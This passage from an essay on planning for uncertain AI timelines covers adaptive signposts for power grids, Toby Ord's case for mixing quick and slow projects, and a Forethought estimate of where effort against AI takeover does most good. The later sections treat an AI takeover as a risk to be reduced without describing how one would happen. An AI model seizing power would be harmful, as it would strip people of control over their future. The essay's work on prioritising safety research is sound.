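A household saving for retirement faces a simpler version of the same problem, because saving too little is much worse than saving too much. In the mid-2000s the economist Arnold Kling considered a future in which output per person in 2025 was more than five times higher, which would have made US retirement programmes easy to pay for. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, output per person actually rose from about $44,000 in 2005 to about $70,000. A couple who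 had stopped saving because they expected the fivefold rise would now regret it badly, whereas a couple who had kept saving would have missed only some holidays if the boom had come.

### Early-warning indicators

An adaptive plan needs a rule for when to change. Lempert and colleagues describe an earlier planning method that uses "signposts", observations that warn planners to change course. The utility could track how many data-centre companies have signed binding contracts, how much power existing data centres draw compared with what they asked for, and how much electricity a typical AI task uses. It would decide beforehand how to respond to each reading, for example by ordering the second stage if binding contracts pass 4,000 megawatts.

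A warning sign must appear early enough to act on. If a plant takes five years to build, a sign of high demand in 2035 has to appear by 2030. The sign must also be clearly more common in one branch than in the others. Suppose superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a sign such as AI doing nearly all AI research by 2032 is three times as likely in worlds where superintelligence arrives by 2050 as in worlds where it doesn't. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by three, from 40:60 to 120:60, so the probability rises to 67%.

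Signposts are probably more useful for planning power grids than for preparing for superintelligence itself. Toby Ord expects the uncertainty about transformative AI to last until it is almost here, when only crude emergency measures will still be possible. He also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk, even though experts agree that an eruption is unlikely.

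### Whether to plan for early or late arrival

Since nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, Ord thinks people who want to help its arrival go well should pursue a mix of work that produces results within a year or two and work that takes much longer, such as founding an organisation, training students or building a new research field. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk already focus heavily on early arrival, perhaps too heavily, though he admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

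Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish and then to have real influence. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless when AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk. A five-year project therefore only needs to be more than 1.25 times as good as a quick one to be the better choice. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He says they shouldn't switch more often than that because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

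Ord separately mentions a drawback that the book example leaves out. Far fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so a year of direct work may be worth more today than in 2031. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

One commenter on his essay accepted the broad range of dates but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would have more effect there. The commenter's reasons were that fewer people are prepared for early arrival, the danger is greater, and planning is easier for a world that closely resembles today's. Work aimed at early arrival would also remain fairly useful if AI came late, while the reverse is less often true. The commenter put the chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years at 50%. With that figure in place of Ord's 20%, a book would keep only half its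 value, so it would have to be twice as good as the quick alternative.

Another commenter doubted that specialists prepare enough for early arrival. A lot of research on problems other than controlling AI seems to assume there will be time to use the results. Nobody has counted how the work is divided, so there isn't much evidence for either this claim or Ord's suspicion.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had examined the leverage argument two months before Ord's essay appeared. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good a person's work does if a given date turns out to be right. For someone trying to prevent AI from taking over, it is

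reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

The usual argument for early arrival covers only the first factor. Forethought's two authors each estimated the second by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power, a catastrophic war or people with bad values ending up in charge. One found the future 29% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other found it 54% more valuable. On their figures, if the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should prefer to work on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If they think 2035 is twice as likely, that threshold rises to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

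Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well pass the first of these tests and should focus on early dates. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People who want to improve a future without a takeover should plan for even later dates, because their work matters only if no takeover happens, which is more likely if society has longer to prepare.

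The numbers behind this comparison are very weak. The authors call several of them "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. One guess is a 65% chance that people with good enough values would be in charge in the 2035 world. Lowering it to 50% would remove the advantage of 2035 over 2027. The method is more useful than the estimates, because it shows that a more dangerous world isn't automatically the best one to work on.

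In a simple model of how a community might divide its effort, doubling the work aimed at a branch always adds the same benefit, so each extra person achieves less than the one before. The best way to divide the effort is then in proportion to each branch's probability multiplied by its leverage. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, as Ord thinks, and work aimed at early arrival has twice the leverage, a third of the effort should go to early arrival. If the chance is 50%, as the commenter thinks, the share is two-thirds. So Ord and the commenter could agree about leverage and still disagree about what most people should do.
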